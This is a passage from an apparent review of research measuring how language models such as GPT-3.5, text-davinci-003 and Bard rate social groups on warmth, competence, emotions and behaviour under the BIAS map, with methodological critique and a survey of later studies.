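A model's earlier answers in a conversation become part of the text it continues. If it has just rated a group 1 for "friendly", it may give a low rating for "help" partly because consistent answers are more common in human writing than inconsistent ones. Some of the correlation between warmth and help would then come from the questionnaire. Researchers can check this by asking about warmth and help in separate conversations, or by reversing the order of the questions. Neither check would show whether the model was repeating the psychologists' published findings, learned during training.

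Surveys of people have a similar weakness. Findor and colleagues note that participants in the original studies each rated between 4 and 25 groups, with no report that the order was random. People who rate many groups in a row may compare them or try to look fair, so Findor and colleagues asked each person about only one group. The equivalent for a model is to start a new conversation for each group.

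Running many tests is another source of error. Six predictors and four behaviours give 24 correlations per model. If none of the links were real, about one of the 24 would reach the usual 5% level of significance by chance. The probability of at least one false positive would be 71% if the tests were independent, though in practice they overlap. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 24. With 20 groups, a correlation then has to reach about .65 instead of .44. Findor and colleagues used a less strict correction, lowering the threshold from .05 to .0048 because they estimated that their 12 overlapping scales amounted to about 10.4 separate tests.

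These corrections cover only the tests that a researcher reports. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that models are so easy to question that researchers can quickly try many prompts and settings, which makes chance findings more likely. How they choose among the versions therefore matters. Jeoung and colleagues compared several wordings and chose mainly by which one produced the fewest refusals. This rule is reasonable because it does not directly favour the wording with the most impressive correlations.

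### Refusals as missing data

Models sometimes decline to rate a group, for example by replying that the answer would be discriminatory. Jeoung and colleagues found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, refused almost every question about "poor Blacks". The other groups it most often refused to rate included poor Whites, Muslims, Mexicans, obese people, welfare recipients and White people in general. One of the OpenAI models they tested, text-davinci-003, refused at most 5% of the time for any group.

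*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that refusal rates were often higher for historically marginalised groups. Among religious groups, every model tested refused most often for Jews and Muslims. Among nationalities, Mexicans always had one of the three highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and French people consistently had some of the lowest.

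These gaps matter because the missing groups are often the ones for which the theory predicts contempt and attack. Leaving them out can raise or lower a correlation. In the example with six invented groups, removing the coldest group raises ρ from .89 to .90, but removing the two coldest lowers it to .80. With only four groups left, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. Partial refusals cause a subtler problem, because if a model answers in only one of ten runs about a group, that group's "average" is a single answer, which may be unusual.

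Researchers can limit the problems that refusals cause by reporting how often the model refused for each group, and by comparing models only on the groups that all of them rated. Refusals are also a behaviour worth studying. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) argues that tests which discard refusals before measuring bias cannot detect whether a model refuses some groups more than others. Its evidence comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not show how common the problem is. It also notes that a refusal can have causes unrelated to prejudice. For example, a model may decline a question about North Koreans because of rules about sanctions.

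### What mediation analysis can show

A researcher can also run the psychologists' mediation analysis on a model's ratings. It can show, for example, whether groups the model rates as cold also get high ratings for contempt, and whether contempt accounts for the link between coldness and attack. The analysis is useful for ruling out explanations. If contempt accounted for none of the link, the BIAS map would describe the model's answers poorly.

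A positive result is much harder to interpret. When the contempt rating and the attack rating come from separate conversations, the first cannot have caused the second, because it was not in the model's input when the model produced the second. Both ratings must come from something the model learned earlier. In a shared conversation, the contempt rating could influence the attack rating, but only because the researcher asked about contempt first. If the researcher asked about attack first, any influence would run the other way.

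General liking can also look like mediation. If the contempt ratings track dislike more closely than the warmth ratings do, contempt will seem to explain the link between warmth and attack, even if the model represents only how much people like each group.

The uncertainty is also larger than it may look. Researchers often estimate it by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on thousands of new samples drawn from the data. Findor and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from their survey answers. With a model, researchers have to resample the social groups, because resampling runs would show only how consistent the model's answers are. Twenty groups are too few to separate the effects of four emotions that rise and fall together. To find out whether a model's representation of contempt changes its answers about attack, a researcher has to alter the representation and observe the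 answers.

### Asking how society views a group

Jeoung and colleagues asked the models how Americans view each group and added, as the psychologists had, that they were not interested in "your personal beliefs". This wording probably makes models refuse less often, since a question about society is easier to answer politely than one about the model's own opinion of Muslims.

The wording of the questions can change the results a great deal, at least when people answer them. In their Slovak survey, Findor and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to answer about either Roma or Hungarians, and to give either their own view or that of most people. As the researchers expected, answers were less favourable when the question was about the Roma and when it asked what most people think.

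The wording had a small effect on stereotypes and a very large effect on behaviour. The table gives the test statistics for each. A higher number is stronger evidence of a difference, and the numbers are comparable within a row.

| Ratings | Effect of the group (Roma or Hungarians) | Effect of the wording (own view or most people's) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and competence | 374 | 18 |
| Emotions | 506 | 621 |
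| Behavioural tendencies | 310 | 1,754 |

Participants' own beliefs about a group's warmth and competence were fairly close to the beliefs they attributed to other Slovaks, but how they said they would act was very different from how they said most people act. The effect of the wording on the behaviour ratings also depended on the group, which was not clearly the case for stereotypes or emotions.

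The gap has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have hidden their own prejudice, even in an online questionnaire, and they may also have overestimated everyone else's, a common error that psychologists call conservative bias. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Findor and colleagues add that the average scores from the four versions are not strictly comparable, although participants seem to have understood the scales in the same way. The study also covers only two groups in one country. Still, the behaviour ratings differ so much that treating the two questions as interchangeable would be unwise. Findor and colleagues conclude that personal stereotypes and shared cultural stereotypes may be distinct and that researchers should measure them separately.

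A model might not react to the change of wording as Slovaks did. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made slight changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, including those of CENTAUR, a model further trained on data from psychology experiments. Learning how much the instruction matters for a particular model therefore requires giving it both versions.

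Conservative bias also makes it harder to judge whether a model's ratings are accurate. The human ratings used for comparison record what people think other people think. A model that matches them has reproduced Americans' impressions of American prejudice, and those impressions may overstate how prejudiced Americans are.

### Reporting a prejudice and holding one

People disagree about whether a model that accurately describes society's prejudices is itself prejudiced, and the answer affects what all of these correlations mean.

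A model that describes what people feel toward a group is arguably not prejudiced, because prejudice is an attitude or emotion, whereas a statement about what others feel is a piece of knowledge. A historian who explains why Europeans persecuted Jews has to describe the envy and suspicion involved, and readers don't assume that the historian shares those feelings. Jeoung and colleagues similarly write that encoding stereotypes is not in itself a problem, and that the danger lies in what may happen when people use the model. A model that had learned nothing about contempt for homeless people would also be worse at recognising discrimination against them or advising someone who had suffered it.

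The other answer is that reporting a prejudice and holding one are harder to separate than the historian's case suggests. Even in people, beliefs about what others think affect behaviour. Findor and colleagues cite Crandall, Eshleman and O'Brien, who found that people closely follow what they believe to be the norm when they express prejudice. They also cite evidence from Duguid and Thomas-Hunt that telling people how common stereotyping is can make them more willing to stereotype.

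The distinction between describing stereotypes and acting on them may be even weaker in a language model. A historian can hold opinions that contradict the ones they describe. A model learns from text which traits, emotions and actions are associated with which groups, and it may use the same associations to describe society and to write a reference for a job applicant. On this view, an accurate report of stereotypes is a warning sign, because it shows that the model has learned associations that could lead it to treat people unequally.

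Asking a model for its own opinion is not enough to establish whether it is prejudiced. If it rates every group equally, it may have no prejudice, or its developers may have trained it to give inoffensive answers to such questions. If it gives the same harsh ratings under both instructions, it may be prejudiced, or it may have failed to distinguish between them.

The first answer seems right that a model can describe contempt in a rating without feeling it or acting on it. The second is right that the same associations could affect other tasks. A questionnaire about society cannot measure how often they do. To measure that, a researcher has to give the model a decision, such as scoring two applications that differ only in the applicant's group, and compare the scores.

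## Models' ratings of groups, emotions and behaviour

Researchers can check whether a model's ratings follow the BIAS map before asking whether it treats groups unequally. Only Jeoung and colleagues seem to have done this check with the full set of questions. In 2023 they tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard. All three linked warmth with help and competence with cooperation, as Americans had in the 2007 telephone survey. The models' ratings of pity and envy fitted the theory less well. The paper also contains several errors, one of which makes the models appear to differ from people on a point where they were alike.

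### The questions

The list of 98 groups covers occupations (nurses, bankers), religions, ethnic groups, political camps, subcultures (goths, hipsters) and people in poverty. The model received separate prompts on traits, emotions and behaviour. The emotion prompt first asked for five keywords describing what Americans feel toward the group, and the behaviour prompt first asked for five verbs describing how Americans treat it. The model then gave its reasons and rated a list of items from 1 to 5.

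Each emotion scale averages two items: "contempt" and "disgust" for contempt, "admire" and "proud" for admiration, "pity" and "sympathy" for pity, and "envious" and "jealous" for envy. The behaviour scales use the same pairs of verbs as the telephone survey. The warmth scale averages "friendly", "sociable", "trustworthy" and "honest", and the competence scale averages "competent", "skilled", "confident" and "assertive".

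Asking for keywords first may have influenced the ratings, because a model that has just written "avoid" will probably give "exclude" a high score. This matters less for the link between warmth and help, because the warmth and help ratings came from different prompts.

Three people also checked a sample of five answers per group and judged that the scores fitted the stated reasons about 94% of the time. They did not judge whether the scores were accurate, and a model can write a fitting reason for almost any score.

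### Warmth and competence

The first table compares the models with the telephone survey. Bold type again marks the links that the theory predicts.

| Link | People (2007) | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and active facilitation | **.73** | **.65** | **.63** | **.66** |
| Competence and active facilitation | .08 | .39 | .32 | .16 |
| Warmth and active harm | **−.55** | **−.44** | **−.41** | **−.23** |
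| Competence and active harm | −.20 | −.21 | .10 | .24 |
| Warmth and passive facilitation | .45 | .55 | .66 | .54 |
| Competence and passive facilitation | **.77** | **.81** | **.60** | **.61** |
| Warmth and passive harm | −.24 | −.44 | −.67 | −.47 |
| Competence and passive harm | **−.68** | **−.38** | **−.51** | **−.15** |

The models rated a longer and less balanced list of groups than people did, so the pattern of the correlations is more reliable than their exact size.

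Active facilitation, or helping, fits the theory best. In every model, it correlated at about .65 with warmth and much more weakly with competence. The smallest gap between the two correlations was .26, in text-davinci-003, which is unlikely to arise by chance with nearly 100 groups. This is the best evidence in the study that the models had learned something more specific than general valence.

The results for cooperation are less clear. All three models associated competence with cooperation, as the theory predicts, but competence was a much better predictor than warmth only in text-davinci-003 (.81 against .55). It was slightly better in Bard and slightly worse in GPT-3.5.

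All three models' ratings of passive harm, such as exclusion, contradict the theory. In the telephone survey, exclusion was linked mainly to low competence, but in the models' ratings it was linked more closely to coldness. This difference matters most for groups such as elderly and disabled people, whom Americans see as warm but not competent. A model that associates exclusion mainly with coldness will tend to underestimate how often people exclude them.

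### Contempt, admiration, pity and envy

| Link | People (2007) | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration and active facilitation | **.59** | **.65** | **.69** | **.66** |
| Admiration and passive facilitation | **.95** | **.73** | **.76** | **.74** |
| Contempt and active facilitation | −.63 | −.73 | −.62 | −.59 |
| Contempt and active harm | **.93** | **.55** | **.51** | **.30** |
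| Contempt and passive harm | **.48** | **.33** | **−.51** (probably an error) | **.44** |
| Pity and active facilitation | **.51** | **−.04** | **−.07** | **.24** |
| Pity and passive harm | **.65** | **.23** | **.36** | **.07** |
| Envy and passive facilitation | **.57** | **.33** | **.59** | **.40** |
| Envy and active harm | **.22** | **−.20** | **.03** | **.05** |

The models mostly linked admiration and contempt to the behaviours the theory predicts. They answered that Americans help and cooperate with the groups they admire, and give less help to groups they hold in contempt. But the link between contempt and attack was much weaker than in people, possibly because the models' attack ratings varied too little from group to group to correlate strongly with anything. Jeoung and colleagues report no clear differences in harm between text-davinci-003's clusters of groups.

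The models failed most clearly to reproduce the human pattern for pity. In the telephone survey, the groups that Americans pity were also the ones they help (correlation .51). In text-davinci-003 (−.04) and GPT-3.5, pity had almost no relation to help. The human estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 groups, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .09 to .78. Even so, if the correlation were equally strong in people and in text-davinci-003, a gap this wide would appear only about once in 45 tries. Bard came closer to the human result on help (.24) but showed no link between pity and exclusion.

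The models' pity ratings also differed from the theory's prediction that people pity only groups they see as warm and incompetent. In all three models, average pity was highest for the coldest and least competent cluster, which included homeless people, drug addicts and criminals. This cluster also scored highest for contempt. Jeoung and colleagues, however, say that their emotion results align with the 2002 human findings.

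When the models explained how economically successful these groups were, they often used words such as "stigma", "poverty" and "difficulty". They may have learned mainly from texts that attribute misfortunes such as homelessness to a lack of opportunity. People pity those they don't blame for their misfortune, so the models' pity ratings would then fit the psychologists' account of where pity comes from, even though they do not fit the map. This explanation is speculative because nobody tested whether the ratings change with the cause of the misfortune.

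It may also matter that two of the models rated hardly any groups as warm but incompetent, the combination expected to elicit pity. Text-davinci-003's cluster of elderly people, women and Christians averaged 4.10 for warmth but also 3.82 for competence, well above the middle of the scale. Bard's cluster that included elderly people scored about 3.5 on both. Only GPT-3.5 came close to the expected combination, with 3.57 for warmth and 2.87 for competence.

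Envy was associated with cooperation in every model, as it was in people. It was not associated with attack in the models, but the evidence for that link in people is also weak.

Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 missed the same two of the theory's 12 predictions, that people help groups they pity and attack groups they envy. A model could match the other ten just by tracking how much people like each group. The emotion ratings therefore give little reason to think these models had learned that different emotions lead to different behaviour. The difference in how well warmth and competence predict help remains the stronger evidence against a single scale of liking.

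### Errors in the published results

Jeoung and colleagues give the correlation between competence and passive facilitation in the 2007 paper by Cuddy and colleagues as −.77, but the true figure is +.77. Cuddy and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing a group as competent elicits passive facilitation. The other 23 human correlations in the table are correct. Jeoung and colleagues write that their models' positive correlations stand "in contrast to" the human findings, but this is one of the closest matches in the study, with .77 for people and .81, .60 and .61 for the models.

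A second figure is almost certainly wrong as well. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives the correlation between contempt and passive harm as −.51, which would mean that Americans exclude the groups they despise less than other groups. The other two models gave .33 and .44. GPT-3.5's own ratings also make the figure hard to believe, because correlations among the same ratings limit one another. For any three ratings *x*, *y* and *z*:

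*r*(*x*, *y*) must lie within *r*(*x*, *z*) × *r*(*y*, *z*) ± √{[1 − *r*(*x*, *z*)²] × [1 − *r*(*y*, *z*)²]}

Let *x* be admiration and *y* contempt. If *z* is passive facilitation, which correlates .76 with admiration and −.67 with contempt, the formula puts the correlation between admiration and contempt between −.99 and −.03. If *z* is passive harm, with printed correlations of −.73 and −.51, the range is −.22 to .96. Both can be true only if the correlation is between −.22 and −.03. GPT-3.5's ratings of admiration and contempt would then have to be nearly unrelated, although the two emotions had strong and opposite links with help and with cooperation. The ratings could be more strongly related if the correlation between contempt and passive harm were .51 instead of −.51.

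It would still be unsafe just to change the sign. The competence row of the same column also contains −.51, so someone may have copied the wrong number, in which case the correct value could be quite different. Only the original ratings could show what it is.

The asterisks that mark statistical significance are unreliable too. GPT-3.5's correlation of .51 between contempt and active harm has none, although it would easily be significant with this many groups. In text-davinci-003's results, a correlation of .19 has two asterisks, while a slightly stronger correlation of −.20 has only one.

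With 98 groups, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant at the 5% level, or about .31 after dividing the 5% by the 24 tests for each model. The correlation between envy and cooperation passes the stricter threshold in all three models, while the one between pity and exclusion passes it only in GPT-3.5. Both thresholds are somewhat too low, because some of the groups are near-synonyms.

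The paper also describes one cluster inconsistently. It calls the cluster more warm than competent when reporting that it attracted high envy, but more competent than warm when reporting that GPT-3.5 gave it the highest scores for active harm. The second description is probably right, because the models' reasons for that cluster's economic position mention wealth, fame and influence, and the clusters in which competence exceeded warmth always included lawyers, rich people and CEOs. A neighbouring cluster, which contains women, men and Democrats, also seems mislabelled. The paper calls it more competent than warm, but in text-davinci-003's averages those groups fall in a cluster where warmth was higher.

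With the labels corrected, two results seem to fit the theory better. Envy was high for successful but cold groups, as the theory predicts, and GPT-3.5 answered that Americans attack those groups more than any others. The second result is surprising because the correlation between envy and attack was only .03. Both findings could hold if the hostility GPT-3.5 reports is related to the groups' coldness or to their politics, since the paper also places Republicans in this cluster. Comparing clusters cannot show which emotion, if any, is associated with the attacks.

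For text-davinci-003, the cluster containing homeless people, drug addicts and criminals has printed average scores of 3.02 for competence and 3.33 for warmth, higher than the 2.61 and 2.53 for a cluster containing immigrants and lower-class people. This is inconsistent with the text, which describes the first cluster as lowest on both scales, and the inconsistency remains unexplained.

One sentence of the paper reverses the meaning of its main result by interpreting the correlation between warmth and active facilitation as evidence that warm people are more likely to help others. The prompts asked how Americans behave toward each group, so the correlation is between a group's warmth and the help it receives.

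These errors don't affect the finding that the models associated help more strongly with warmth than with competence, but they do affect any conclusion that depends on the comparison between models and people, on GPT-3.5's contempt ratings or on which cluster attracts envy.

### Groups missing from Bard's results

Bard almost always refused to answer about "poor Blacks", and its refusals left large gaps in its results. The paper's cluster table has a dash for Bard beside Black people, Black professionals, poor Blacks, Asians, welfare recipients and rednecks. White people, poor Whites and obese people are also absent from the map of its ratings. Bard's correlations therefore leave out most of the groups that Americans define by race and some of those they most associate with poverty.

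The two OpenAI models refused far less often, and with no obvious pattern. GPT-3.5's highest refusal rate for any group was about 14%. The groups it most often refused to answer about included young people, white-collar workers, elderly people and students, whom developers have no special reason to protect. Its refusals look more accidental than Bard's, which seem to result from a rule or from training on sensitive topics.

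Bard did rate Black people, poor Blacks and welfare recipients when Jeoung and colleagues used an older set of questions that asked about one favourable trait at a time, such as "sincere" or "capable". The longer prompts began by asking for keywords that describe the group, which comes closer to requesting a stereotype. Unfavourable items may also lead to refusals, since models often declined to rate groups on negative traits in pilot tests for *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025). If models also decline to rate negative emotions and behaviour, "disgust" and "attack" are harder to measure than "admire" and "help", and the evidence will be weakest on the most harmful treatment.

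### Later studies

Only one later study seems to have repeated the emotion ratings. Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, used the same 98 groups but measured warmth and competence differently. They mainly report results for Llama 3.3-70B, a model that Meta released in late 2024. They presented two groups at a time, asked which was warmer or more competent, and repeated each comparison in both orders. They then used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, which gives each group a hidden score *u* and an amount of noise *σ*:

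probability of choosing group A over group B = Φ[(*u*A − *u*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)]

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If doctors scored 1 for warmth and lawyers scored −0.5, and the noise for each was 1, the model would pick doctors over lawyers about 86% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that best reproduce all the model's choices.

A forced choice separates groups that a five-point scale rates the same. When Wu and colleagues used direct ratings for comparison, more than a third of the groups received identical warmth scores. Ties on a five-point scale can weaken correlations and may partly explain why contempt predicted attack so poorly in 2023.

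Wu and colleagues sorted the groups into four clusters and asked the model to rate each group for the four emotions. Every emotion peaked where the theory puts it:

| Cluster | Example groups | Highest-scoring emotion | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Doctors, teachers | Admiration | 3.58 |
| Warm and less competent | House cleaners, southerners | Pity | 3.26 |
| Cold and competent | CEOs, lawyers | Envy | 2.52 |
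| Cold and less competent | Criminals, goths | Contempt | 2.62 |

In each row, the named emotion was higher for that cluster than for the other three. Pity peaked for warm, less competent groups, whereas the three older models had given the most pity to cold, incompetent ones. The newer model may have learned a more human-like pattern, but the methods also differ. Wu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that "warm" means warmer than the average group on the list, which makes it more likely that every combination of high or low warmth and competence will include some groups. They also used four clusters instead of five, which makes homeless people and drug addicts less likely to form their own cluster. Running both procedures on the same model would show whether the model or the method caused the difference.

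Contempt was highest for the cold, less competent groups and envy was highest for CEOs and lawyers, but both averaged below the midpoint of a five-point scale. Ratings within a cluster varied by up to about a point. The study provides reasonable support for the link between stereotypes and emotions in one model, but it did not cover help, attack, cooperation or exclusion.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) used questions close to the behaviour items, adapted from a survey in which Americans read a short description of someone with a mental health condition and say how close they would be willing to get to that person. Most of the models showed at least as much stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia as toward depression or an ordinary case. GPT-4o agreed to be friends with a person with alcohol dependence,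 but not to work closely with them, socialise with them, live next door to them or have them marry into the family. Bigger and newer models showed about as much stigma as smaller and older ones.

Refusing to work or live beside someone is close to passive harm, so these answers suggest that newer models still associate some groups with exclusion. The answers do not test the BIAS map, because the models did not rate warmth, competence or emotions. A model could also be reacting to the symptoms described rather than to a stereotype of the group.

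*Assessing GPT's Bias Towards Stigmatized Social Groups* (2025) put similar questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o about Americans and North Koreans with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. It asked how the model itself would feel about renting a room to such a person or having one as a neighbour, without mentioning society's view. It also repeated every question with the scale reversed, so that 0 meant "definitely unwilling" instead of "definitely willing". This helps identify a model that tends to give low numbers whatever the question, because it would seem welcoming on one scale and hostile on the other.

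*SDARE-Bench* (2026) covers both emotions and behaviour, but it labels conversations about stigmatised people instead of using ratings. Its labels for prejudice include contempt, disgust and "patronising pity", and its labels for discrimination include avoidance and withholding help. The 2023 pity scale averaged patronising pity and sympathy, which could have opposite effects on helping, so separating them might help to explain the 2023 results. But each response gets only one label for its main emotion and one for its main harmful behaviour, so a response that offers help but also avoids the person, as the theory predicts for pity, would be labelled only as avoidance.

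Other researchers have asked models about groups' traits but not about emotions or behaviour toward them. Ostrow and Lopez reused the trait prompts of Jeoung and colleagues, accepted their validation, and relied on the 2007 human study to connect stereotypes with harmful treatment. *MIST* (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for biased associations along the dimensions of stereotypes, without the four emotions. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* used models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Any two of its six models ranked Chinese regions similarly for competence, with correlations of .80 to .94, so current models still share stereotypes. The study had the models rate traits and choose between people, but not rate pity, contempt, help or attack.

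No published study appears to have asked any model released in 2025 or 2026 both the emotion and the behaviour questions, and the 2023 correlations may not hold for these models. In the regional ratings, newer models rated competent groups as less warm, whereas the 2023 models rated large clusters of groups high on both scales or low on both. If the newer pattern extends beyond the regional ratings, the links with help and exclusion could be closer to what the theory predicts than they were in 2023, or could have changed in some other way. The study would be easy to repeat because Jeoung and colleagues have published their prompts and code.

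## Stereotypes and emotions in indirect tests and free text

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a story, a character or a biography than for a rating of a social group from 1 to 5, and a model that gives careful ratings may still write in stereotypes. Researchers have therefore looked for stereotypes in text that models write freely, and in indirect tests whose questions are about something other than the group. Most of this work measures only which traits models associate with each group. A few studies touch on emotion, and almost none cover how people treat the group.

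### Scoring words and sentences

The simplest way to score a text is to count words. Ostrow and Lopez used the 2021 dictionary by Nicolas and colleagues, which sorts words by topic. They counted words about morality and sociability as warmth, and words about ability and agency as competence. The dictionary covered only 45% of the different words that people and models used when they could choose freely.

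For the remaining words, Ostrow and Lopez measured closeness of meaning with embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a*₁ × *b*₁ + *a*₂ × *b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, the warmth keywords averaged (3, 4), and "gentle" was at (4, 3). As vectors, both have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = .96. A word at (4, −3) would score 0. Ostrow and Lopez counted a word as a warmth or competence word if its similarity to the average of that category's keywords was above .55, the cut-off that best reproduced the dictionary's sorting.

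Opposites such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" appear in similar sentences, so embeddings often place them close together. A high similarity shows that a word is about warmth, but the word may still be an insult. The resulting percentages measure how much of a text concerns warmth or competence better than they measure how favourably it describes the group.

Word lists also miss meanings that depend on the whole sentence. This is true even of the largest, Words of Warmth, which covers more than 42,000 words and phrases. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) quotes a post that asks believers in a god to leave a meeting so that it can continue "for the grown ups only". None of the post's words is an insult, but readers gave it the lowest possible score for how competent it makes religious people seem.

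Ayesh and colleagues had four to seven people score each of 1,633 pairs of a post and a target, such as women or a politician, from −3 to +3. When they split the scores at random into two halves, the averages correlated at .76 for trust, .68 for sociability and .56 for competence. GPT-4o, given instructions but no examples, matched the average human score for 43% of posts on trust, 44% on sociability and 34% on competence. It was within one point at least 80% of the time. The newer GPT-5.2 did slightly worse under the same conditions.

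Automatic scores are therefore more useful for averages over many texts than for single sentences. Competence also seems harder to score than warmth, for people as well as models. Noisy scores weaken correlations, so a study of free text could find that competence predicts little simply because it measured competence badly.

### Kinder descriptions, similar rankings

In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez compared GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 with 97 people, most of them under 36. They asked how society views women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Both the people and the models rated each group on favourable traits, picked the trait that fitted it best, and gave their own keywords.

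The models' ratings were more favourable than people's. Average human ratings ranged from about 2 to 4 on the five-point scale, while the models' stayed between 3 and 4. But the order of the groups was similar. People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated women warmest and men most competent, with gay men, lesbians and bisexual people close together in the middle. Unlike the others, Gemini tended to give lower competence scores to the groups it rated as warmer.

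Ostrow and Lopez describe the agreement between models and people as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. With only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about .79 to be statistically significant, so the moderate agreement on warmth could easily be due to chance.

The models' keywords were also more positive than the human participants'. For nonbinary people, the human participants most often wrote "confused" and "weird", followed by "brave", while GPT-3.5's most frequent words were "inclusive", "diverse" and "empathetic". The human participants, Gemini and Llama 2 all described heterosexual people as "normal".

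In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) found the same favourable tone when two chatbots listed traits for 87 social categories. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the traits averaged .19 for GPT-3.5 and .26 for Mixtral. They averaged −.03, or roughly neutral, for a version of Llama 3 that its developers had not yet trained as a chatbot. Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that safety training makes chatbots more positive. However, the three models come from different companies, so comparing Llama 3 before and after chatbot training would be a fairer test.

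If training makes a model more positive about every group to the same degree, the links in the BIAS map could remain, because correlations across groups depend on the differences between groups, not the overall level. Those differences are harder to detect, however, when a model's ratings fall within a narrow range.

### What the stereotypes are about

Warmth and competence account for only part of what models associate with social groups. Nicolas and Caliskan asked each model for 50 characteristics that most Americans would ascribe to a group. They used 1,366 terms for the 87 categories, such as "millionaire" for rich people. They then sorted the answers by topic with dictionaries and an algorithm that groups words by their embeddings.

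Fourteen dimensions covered between 88% and 94% of the answers. Ability, assertiveness, morality and sociability, the components of competence and warmth, were the most common, but together they covered only about 54% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and 63% from Llama 3. Much of the rest concerned beliefs, status, appearance and health. *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025) added ChatGPT 4.5 and found largely the same dimensions across models.

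One of the 14 dimensions is emotion, which made up 5 to 7% of the answers. It covers emotions that members of a group supposedly have, such as "dejected" or "unhappy", not emotions that others feel toward them. An answer that describes poor people as unhappy is therefore not in itself an expression of pity or contempt.

The models resembled people much more in which topics they raised than in how favourable they were about each one. Across topics, the models' and people's frequencies correlated at .94 to .96, but their favourability correlated at only .11 to .27. For example, people's associations about health were clearly negative (−.31), while GPT-3.5's were positive (.18).

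The 2025 paper also compared models' answers about society's stereotypes with their answers about "personal" ones. The dimensions in the two sets of answers overlapped heavily, although some topics came up more often in one set than the other. The Slovak survey had a similar result for stereotypes but not for behaviour, so a model's answers about behaviour might still depend on the wording.

How warm or competent a group seems differs from how readily warmth or competence comes to mind when people think of it. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when they describe the two in their own words, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* calls a group's position on a dimension such as warmth "direction" and the dimension's prominence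 "representativeness", and shows that the two also differ in model outputs. GPT-3.5's words for men and women were similarly warm, but more of its words for women were about warmth. It associated engineers and musicians with similar levels of competence, but competence came up more often for engineers. Direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence.

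How much a trait matters to the model's overall evaluation of a group depends on how prominent the trait is in its description. When many of GPT-3.5's words for a group concerned competence, the model gave better overall evaluations to groups it described as more competent. When few of the words did, competence made no clear difference. A questionnaire makes the model rate competence for every group, so correlations from ratings may overstate how much competence matters when the model writes about a group for which it rarely mentions it.

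Those overall evaluations are the closest that Nicolas and Caliskan come to measuring prejudice. In their 2024 study, the average favourability of the traits GPT-3.5 listed explained 24% of the variation in how positively it rated the groups. Adding the dimensions raised this to 53%. Extra predictors nearly always raise this figure, but the researchers used a method that drops or shrinks those that contribute little. How positively a model rates a group therefore seems to depend on which traits it associates with the group, as well as on how favourable they are.

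### Hardship in stories

A list of traits is more informative if it predicts what a model writes when nobody asks about stereotypes. Nicolas and Caliskan report that the listed traits predicted model outputs in unrelated tasks, such as telling stories about the same groups.

Ostrow and Lopez found a looser match. They asked their three models for stories and character descriptions, about 50 texts per group, and counted the words about warmth and competence. The percentages followed the human survey less closely than the models' ratings had, although the order of the groups on competence was still similar. To find the words most typical of each group, they used a ratio:

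ratio = probability of the word in texts about the group / probability of the word in all the texts

If "challenges" made up 6 in every 1,000 words about nonbinary people and 2 in every 1,000 overall, its ratio would be 3. With so few texts, one unusual story can give a word the highest ratio, which may be why GPT-3.5's most typical word for men was "dragon".

The pattern is clearer in the stories themselves, which often focused on hardship when the characters were nonbinary, bisexual or lesbian. A nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood" and people whispered about them. A lesbian character faced discrimination throughout her life. Villagers condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". Some of this reflects the discrimination that such people really face, but Ostrow and Lopez object that the stories make pain the most typical feature of these characters'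 lives, even though the stories could be about anything.

These stories resemble pity in that the characters are not to blame for their suffering, and the narrator seems to be on their side.

The match with the BIAS map is otherwise poor. People and models in this study rated bisexual and nonbinary people relatively low on both warmth and competence. According to the map, such groups should evoke contempt, which is roughly what the villagers feel, rather than pity. The models in *STEREOMAP* also assigned the most pity to groups seen as cold and incompetent. Hardship can also raise a character's apparent competence, because "courageous" and "resilient" count as competence words.

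Ostrow and Lopez did not score emotions, so pity is only one reading of the stories. To test this reading, readers would have to judge separately what the narrator and the other characters feel, since a writer can describe contempt to arouse sympathy for its victim.

### Patterns across 650,000 stories

If women work as secretaries far more often than other characters do in a model's stories, the stories show a stereotype, even though each one is unremarkable on its own. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in about 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages.

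Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model filled in everything else. Three other language models then read each story and recorded the character's age, job, education and other attributes, 19 in all. Le Jeune and colleagues measured the strength of each association by its "lift":

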